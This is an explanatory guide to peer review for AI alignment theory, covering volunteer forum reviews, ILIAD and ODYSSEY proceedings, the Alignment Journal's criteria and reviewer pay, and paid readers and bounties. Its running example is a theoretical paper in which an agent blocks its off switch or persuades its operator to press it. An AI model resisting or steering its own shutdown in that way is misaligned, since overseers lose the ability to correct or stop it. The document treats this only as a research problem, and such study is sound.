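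Attendance often fades for ordinary reasons such as exams, children or a new job. *AI Alignment Corvallis* once met weekly to discuss papers and then go out for food, but LessWrong now marks it as inactive. To give people a stronger incentive to attend, the learning-theory course charged $200 and planned to refund $25 for each week attended and the last $50 on completion. Friends may find a deposit awkward, but they can set the dates in advance, cancel only when fewer than three people can come, and let anyone leave without explaining after the eighth meeting.

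If nobody in a group can check the mathematics, the members should say so in the record instead of approving the proof because it looks reasonable. They can still test small cases, as the opponent did with policy C, and write the proof in Lean if one of them knows how. Hiring someone may not be realistic. Dovetail's organiser looked into paying contractors to write proofs of two known theorems in Lean and gave up because it would have cost far too much. For a single doubtful step, the group can write to a lecturer in probability, who is more likely to answer now that four people have agreed on exactly which line they don't trust.

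## Paid reviewers and formal peer review

Everyone who has helped with the shutdown draft so far has done it as a favour, without promising to read all of it. Journal reviewers do make that promise, and alignment researchers have tried several times to arrange that kind of review for their own field, at first without money.

### Three volunteers

In 2021 Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret set out to review Alignment Forum posts about as thoroughly as academic referees would. According to *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, they wanted a better idea of what peer review for alignment would look like and hoped to learn enough to write guidelines for an official process on the forum. Members of the LessWrong team supported the project, but it was never official.

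In *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review* (2021), Shimi asked readers which posts to review, and many of those who replied suggested their own. John Wentworth listed several that he was confident in and wanted people to attack, and said he would accept "this seems true but not useful" as an objection. Another respondent had co-written a post meant to explain why quantum computing wouldn't bring anyone closer to aligned AI, but some readers then asked him why he thought it would. He wanted a reviewer to tell him what had gone wrong.

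One commenter asked whether the three reviewers would get authors' permission first. Academic review is usually private, and the commenter thought the prospect of a public review might stop some people from writing. Shimi replied that anyone who publishes on an open research forum should value a thoughtful review, but agreed that the reviewers ought to notify authors. The commenter still wanted them to ask for consent, arguing that even accomplished authors already hesitated to post for fear of losing reputation, and that on a forum an author's friends will actually read the review. The disagreement had little effect in practice because authors had volunteered their work for the first reviews.

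One of the reviews shows what three careful readers can and can't do. It covered Daniel Kokotajlo's post about what AI developers could build with current methods and a trillion times more computing power. He described five possible systems, including a simulation of evolution. He argued that anyone who found them plausible should put most of their probability on transformative AI arriving by the time that much computing power is available. Ajeya Cotra had put only half there in a well-known report.

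Shimi wrote *Review of “Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute”*, and the other two approved it. The three began the review with a summary to make sure they had understood the post. They found the scenarios worrying and agreed with the general point, but complained that readers had to search the references for the supporting detail. Their main objection was that the post mattered only if computing power could grow that much in a short time, and that Kokotajlo never defended this assumption.

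Kokotajlo thanked the reviewers and replied that he had not made the assumption and didn't believe it. He was working within Cotra's framework, in which one first estimates how much extra computing power would be enough and deals with projections afterwards. An organiser of LessWrong's annual review later agreed that the objection misdescribed the post. The answer to the objection was in Cotra's report, which the reviewers had warned they hadn't studied in full.

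If the reviewers had first shown Kokotajlo two sentences stating what they thought he was assuming, he could have corrected them before they wrote the rest of the review. An author can ask any reviewer to start this way. The misreading was still informative, because three researchers had tried hard to follow the post and still misunderstood its premise.

The three published at least one other full review, in June 2021. By early 2022 somebody involved described the project as "dead at the moment" in a comment under *Promising posts on AF that have fallen through the cracks*. None of the reviewers had enough time for work that deep.

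### Authors reviewing each other

The organisers of the first ILIAD conference required everyone who submitted a paper to the proceedings to review two others, assigned at random. They published nine papers, more than eight months after the conference. In *Proceedings of ILIAD* they called the delay "silly" and said the process should take two months at most.

Unlike posting on a forum, random assignment guarantees every paper a reader. But people often reviewed work outside their expertise, and the organisers struggled to apply a consistent standard. Such a system might send the shutdown draft to a neural network specialist who has never heard of utility indifference.

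For the second issue, linked to the 2025 ODYSSEY conference, the organisers chose reviewers for their expertise and offered them $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one, and $100 more for writing a short public assessment of the paper. They promised to pay the same for negative reviews as for positive ones. Papers averaged two and a half reviews at about $300 each, so with the $100 for the assessment, reviewing a paper cost around $850.

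The first reports arrived promptly, but after the conference reviewers were slower to answer the authors' responses. The organisers wondered whether pay should depend on the whole exchange instead of only the first report, though they noted that the conference deadline might explain why the first reports were prompt. As of April 2026, they hadn't paid the reviewers or asked what they thought of the payments. They also had no group of unpaid reviewers for comparison, so ODYSSEY shows that a small field can organise paid review, but not that paying reviewers improved the reviews.

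The organisers were flexible about subject matter. When asked whether they would consider a paper that sorted the many definitions of "agent", they said they would love to see one. They judged a proposal by whether the topic was worth studying and whether any other venue could review the paper substantially better. Authors could also publish the same work elsewhere, before or afterwards.

### The reviewer abstract

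The public assessment is called a reviewer abstract. One of the reviewers writes it for people deciding whether to read further, and it appears beside the author's abstract on an accepted paper. Without it, readers learn only that the paper was accepted, although several experts may have spent days finding its flaws.

Reviewers may point out limitations that authors rarely mention in their own abstracts. In one ODYSSEY paper, Abram Demski examines when an agent that follows a certain decision theory would not want to change how it makes decisions. The reviewer, Daniel Alexander Herrmann, explained the paper's two theorems and warned that they rest on strong assumptions, including that copies of an agent can recognise each other and coordinate. He added that readers hoping for new mathematics might find the proofs "anticlimactic", because the paper's contribution is to clarify the concepts.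 An anonymous reviewer of another paper described its main result as a fairly straightforward but useful extension of known results.

The organisers asked for 150 to 500 words and told reviewers to describe a weakness rather than call something weak. They had feared quarrels between authors and reviewers over the wording, but there were very few. A somewhat shorter one for a paper based on the shutdown example might read:

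> The paper describes an agent that doesn't mind being switched off but still blocks its off switch, because a slightly better plan happens to run past the switch. The arithmetic is simple and correct. Giving the agent a bonus for each press doesn't solve the problem in this example. With a small bonus it still blocks the switch, and with a large one it talks the operator into pressing. The author chose the numbers to get this result, and with other numbers a bonus can work. The paper assumes an agent with one fixed utility and doesn't discuss trained systems. People who design incentives around off switches may find it useful. Readers who know the literature on utility indifference can skip the first half.

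A stranger learns more from this than from the word "accepted". A member of a critique group can also write it without a journal, and the author can put it at the top of the post with the member's name.

### The Alignment Journal

The people behind the proceedings are now helping to start a permanent journal for the field, the Alignment Journal. Its eight senior editors decide what it publishes. One is Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an MIT computer scientist who has worked on the off-switch game, a mathematical model of whether an AI system would let a person turn it off. Another is Vanessa Kosoy, who once waited more than five weeks for a comment on one of her own posts. The seven advisers, who don't normally handle papers, include Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026.

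A senior editor usually recruits a specialist, called an action editor, to lead the review of a paper. The full board hears appeals. An adviser can agree to act as ombudsman and hear complaints against the editors, which may reassure an author who doesn't know them.

The journal has started later than its founders hoped. They had said it might take its first submissions in April 2026 at the earliest. In early September they were inviting selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. There is no confirmation that submissions have opened to everyone or that the journal has published a paper. Until then, an author with a suitable manuscript can email the editors to ask for an invitation.

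The scope fits alignment theory unusually well. A submission should make a claim that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. That could be a theorem, a formal framework, or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". The editors especially welcome work on subjects including decision theory, agent foundations and moral philosophy. For now, they are unlikely to review papers on AI governance or on how people interact with AI systems.

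They also want more negative results, including counterexamples to claimed guarantees, impossibility theorems and attempts at formalisation that failed for a reason the author can explain. Forum readers seldom see these failed attempts. An author who spent six months on a definition that turned out to be hopeless usually has nothing to post, so the next person repeats the work.

### Would the shutdown paper get in?

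The journal has three criteria for acceptance: correctness, insight and value.

Correctness requires sound arguments as well as sound mathematics, and authors have to give each caveat the prominence it deserves, in the abstract if necessary. For the shutdown paper, the assumption of one fixed utility would belong in the abstract.

Insight means that the paper improves the principled understanding of intelligent systems. It doesn't have to be new in the strict sense, since the editors will accept a synthesis of existing work if it meets all three criteria. At present the shutdown paper has an example and a failed repair, and both depend on particular numbers. The author could do better by asking when a bonus works. In the critique group's version, the operator presses the switch with probability 0.5 under policy A, 0.01 under B and 0.99 under C. A bonus of b adds 0.5b to the value of A, so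 A beats B if

0.49b > (value of B) − (value of A)

and A beats C if

0.49b < (value of A) − (value of C)

A bonus b can satisfy both conditions only if the first difference is smaller than the second, which means that A must be worth more than the average of B and C. If A is worth 10, B 11 and C 9, the average is also 10, so no bonus works. If C is worth 8 instead, the average falls to 9.5 and a bonus of 3 works. The author now has a rule that holds for any three values and explains both cases the group found by hand.

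The third criterion, value, is the most demanding. A paper should be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now, and the editors say it isn't enough to be useful to someone at some time. The rule about averages is neat, but a mathematician could derive it in a few minutes. The paper would have a better chance if it covered any number of policies and any probability of a press, and showed what follows for a method somebody has seriously proposed.

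Editors desk-reject work that fails the criteria, meaning they decline it without sending it to reviewers. Most of the common cases they list are experimental work, such as benchmark papers, or findings about a model's internals without a formal claim about what such findings can establish. The two most relevant to theorists are position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution and surveys without deep synthesis. Riedel, one of the two managing editors, expects the staff to turn away low-quality submissions by hand at first. The published rules don't guarantee an explanation, so an author who mainly wants criticism may get none from a desk rejection.

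### What happens during review

Most of what is known about the Alignment Journal's review process comes from its team's tentative plans of April 2026, and the editors may have changed some of them since.

Papers that pass the first screening will appear on the journal's website during review. Any researcher can then offer to review one, and the editor will judge volunteers by their expertise, like any other candidates. This copies the best feature of a forum, where people comment because they are interested. Authors can also suggest reviewers, but editors will usually invite at most one of those suggested. The disadvantage for authors is that if a listed paper is never published, anyone can infer that the journal rejected it or the author withdrew it.

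Reviewers stay anonymous during the discussion, which is private. If the journal accepts the paper, it publishes the reviewers' names by default, and they can sign the reviewer abstract. The founders think privacy makes conversations more honest and protects junior reviewers from reprisals. They concede that a reviewer could still unfairly get a good paper rejected without being identified. Authors aren't anonymous, because they must already have posted the paper under their own names, so the journal can't hide a theorist's lack of affiliation from reviewers.

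Authors who disagree with the reviewer abstract can ask for changes, and they can withdraw the paper if neither the reviewer nor the editor agrees to them. Authors and reviewers may use LLMs freely, unlike on LessWrong, but they remain responsible for what they submit.

An unaffiliated theorist can also volunteer as a reviewer, perhaps before having anything to submit. At ODYSSEY, reviewers could see the other reports on a paper after submitting their own. Comparing their own report with two by experts is a good way for theorists to learn what they tend to miss, and few people outside a university get the chance.

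### The proposed pay

The founders expected to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 for a review. As a starting point, they suggested $100 plus $20 per page, excluding appendices, and double that for an excellent review. Reviewers would get another $100 for each week they finished ahead of a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract.

For a 20-page paper, the basic fee is 100 + 20 × 20 = $500. A standard review that arrives a week early earns $600. An excellent one that arrives two weeks early, from the person who also writes the reviewer abstract, earns 2 × 500 + 200 + 300 = $1,500. The same formula gives these amounts for other lengths:

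| Length of the paper | Standard review, on time | Standard review, one week early | Excellent review, two weeks early, with reviewer abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pages | $200 | $300 | $900 |
| 20 pages | $500 | $600 | $1,500 |
| 40 pages | $900 | $1,000 | $2,300 |

The academic who spent 10 to 15 hours on his last review would have earned $40 to $60 an hour for the $600 version. That is decent pay for a doctoral student but probably too little to attract a senior researcher at an AI company.

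The speed bonus is the same for papers of any length, so reviewers of short papers can earn more by being fast than by being excellent. Finishing a five-page paper in one week adds $300, while making the review excellent adds only $200. At 20 pages, excellence adds $500, which is more than the speed bonus. Short papers with one delicate definition are common in alignment theory, and a hurried reviewer is most likely to approve these without enough scrutiny.

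The founders also foresaw that editors might overpay their friends and that reviewers might suspect that praise pays better than criticism. Some people can't accept the money, including many government employees and foreign graduate students on education visas. The founders want to let them send it to a charity instead, but admit that this is a weaker incentive. They call the scheme an experiment and say they will change or scrap it if it has bad effects.

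The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, is covering the journal's first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has added some money, and NTT Research, where Riedel works, contributes in kind. The founders consider about $3,000 per paper a reasonable average for reviewers' pay because they estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. They plan to charge authors nothing.

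One person suggested charging a deposit, which authors would lose if reviewers judged their paper to be worthless machine-written text. When told this might alarm universities, the same person proposed charging only independent researchers. The deposit would then fall entirely on the people least able to claim the money back from an employer. The journal's published rules don't include a deposit. The physics journal Quantum seems to manage without one. It waives its fee of about $700 for almost anyone who asks, and one of its reviewers says the papers he gets are still of reasonable quality.

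### The preprint requirement

Authors must post a paper on arXiv, SSRN, ECCC, PhilPapers or PsyArXiv before they submit it to the Alignment Journal. A LessWrong post doesn't count. The editors make exceptions for types of paper that the appropriate site doesn't accept, but they don't mention one for authors who have trouble getting an account approved.

arXiv, the usual choice for mathematics and computer science, may cause such trouble. A theorist with no institutional address and no earlier papers there should expect to need an endorsement from an established author in the same subject. arXiv revises these rules from time to time, so it is worth reading the current version a month or two before the paper is ready.

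Endorsers vouch that the author and the paper belong in the subject. They don't referee the paper, so an endorsement isn't evidence that the proof is right. It's best to ask someone who has already engaged with the work, such as Dr Brandt, who can endorse the author without much extra reading. A member of the critique group with papers on arXiv would do just as well.

The other sites don't use arXiv's endorsement system, though each has its own subject area and submission checks. PhilPapers would suit a paper whose main contribution is an argument about what accepting shutdown means. ECCC is for computational complexity and PsyArXiv is for psychology, so neither would be a good fit for the shutdown paper.

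### Does paying reviewers help?

The best evidence on paying reviewers comes from medicine. In a trial, the journal *Critical Care Medicine* offered $250 per review to some of the people it invited. Those offered money completed reviews for 50% of invitations, compared with 42% for those offered nothing. Review quality was about the same in both groups.

Out of 100 paid invitations, 50 led to a review, at a total cost of $12,500. The journal would have received 42 of those reviews without paying, so each of the eight additional reviews cost about $1,560. An editor who has other people to invite would do better to invite them and save the money. Paying may make more sense in alignment theory, where perhaps ten people can judge a given paper and there may be nobody else to invite.

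The trial is weak evidence about the Alignment Journal's scheme, because everyone who was paid got the same amount. A flat fee encourages people to agree to review but doesn't reward careful reading. Doubling the pay for an excellent review might encourage more care, or it might only encourage longer reports, since Goldberg and colleagues found that people rate padded reviews more highly. Nobody seems to have tested such a bonus in a field like this one.

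The Unjournal pays for criticism of papers but doesn't publish the papers themselves. It posts each evaluation with ratings and the authors' responses. Authors can submit their own work and can still publish it in a journal. The Unjournal concentrates on quantitative work in economics, policy and other social sciences, so a theorem about shutdown is outside its scope. The model would otherwise suit theorists, who often want the evaluation more than the publication.

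### Hiring a reader

An author with a few hundred dollars can hire a reviewer directly. This makes most sense when free readers haven't settled a specific doubt. For the averaging step in the shutdown proof, a doctoral student in probability is as good as a professor and more likely to need the money. For the definition, the author needs somebody who has worked with utility indifference, and may have to ask several people. An expert's opinion on whether the problem matters is worth having, but the author shouldn't pay for it, because an expert could probably give it in a one-line email.

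ODYSSEY's $200 for a useful review is a sensible guide to the price, and the Alignment Journal's proposed formula gives the same amount for five pages. The fee should be fixed in advance, whatever the verdict. It helps to pay as soon as the report arrives, before opening it. Hinting at more work can undermine these precautions, since a reviewer who hopes for a second job may be reluctant to say that the first draft is beyond repair.

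The author also has to say exactly what the reader should check:

> I'd like to pay you $200 to check the attached three pages. Please recalculate the values of the three policies. Then look for a case that meets the assumptions on page 1 and contradicts the claim on page 3. I expect this to take about three hours. Please stop after four and tell me which parts you didn't reach. You needn't comment on the style or on whether the problem is important. I'll pay the same whatever you find. Do you have any connection with this work that I should mention? May I name you in the acknowledgements?

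Asking the reader which parts they didn't reach matters because the author will otherwise tend to assume that a page without comments is fine.

A conflict of interest doesn't always rule a reader out. Someone who has published a rival condition for shutdown has a motive to find fault, and may therefore be an excellent critic. A friend, a co-author or someone who hopes to work with the author has a motive to be kind, which is worse. Either way, the author should disclose the connection along with the payment. The note under the post could say: "Maria Lind checked the calculations for a fee of $200 and found one error, which I have corrected. She did not assess the definition." Readers then know which part of the paper an expert has examined, which they couldn't learn from a thank-you alone.

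Some authors instead offer a bounty, a reward for the first person who finds an error. The author pays nothing if nobody succeeds, so readers risk working for nothing. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the draft contains a serious error, and a 50% chance of finding it in four hours if it exists. A $200 bounty is then worth 0.1 × 0.5 × 200 = $10 on average to that reader, or $2.50 an hour. The sounder a draft looks, the less a reader can expect to earn by checking it. An unclaimed bounty is therefore poor evidence that the draft is right, unless the author knows that someone tried to find an error.

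Bounties work better for objections that are quick to make and easy to verify. The shutdown paper's author could offer $100 for the first link to an earlier publication of the same example, and $100 for the first case that meets the stated assumptions and breaks the rule about averages. A specialist who remembers the right paper can claim the first bounty in two minutes. The announcement should give a closing date, exclude typos and name a third person to settle disputes. Most importantly, the author can't add an assumption after seeing a counterexample and then refuse to pay.

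Paying a reviewer a small fixed fee plus a bounty for serious errors avoids some of the problems of using either alone. The fee gets someone to read the work, and the bounty gives them a reason to keep looking for errors after the first page seems fine. Because the bounty also gives them a reason to exaggerate minor problems, the author has to define what counts as a serious error before the review begins.

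### Conferences and workshops

Machine-learning conferences review thousands of papers a year, including some alignment theory. Seb Farquhar, who was considering a paid journal for the field a few years before the current one, listed the reasons alignment researchers often avoid such venues. They are slow, with four months counting as a good turnaround. Few of their reviewers know alignment, so the reviews are weak, with complaints about side issues. Many alignment researchers have also never learned to write papers that get accepted, which he said takes up a good part of a doctoral student's first year or two. An independent researcher replied that he lacked this skill himself and had found it too hard to learn without someone to teach him.

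Conferences on learning theory are a better match for work that is mostly proofs. Reviewers for ALT, the conference on algorithmic learning theory, may not read past the first 12 pages, according to its 2026 *Submission instructions*, so the main results and an outline of the arguments have to fit there. Authors may not submit substantially the same paper to another conference with proceedings at the same time. These reviewers might be interested in a theorem about what an agent can learn while its operators retain an off switch. They would probably question whether the shutdown example is relevant to the conference, since it involves no learning.

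Workshops are smaller meetings, often attached to the big conferences. They are easier to get into and more likely to accept unfinished ideas, but attending can be expensive and the quality of review varies a lot. Publishing in one doesn't necessarily rule out submitting the result to a journal later. The Alignment Journal will consider an expanded version of a workshop or conference paper if the author cites the original, tells the editors about it and adds something substantial. New theoretical results may qualify, but restoring proofs that were cut for space doesn't, so an author with only those to add would do better to seek criticism of the next result.
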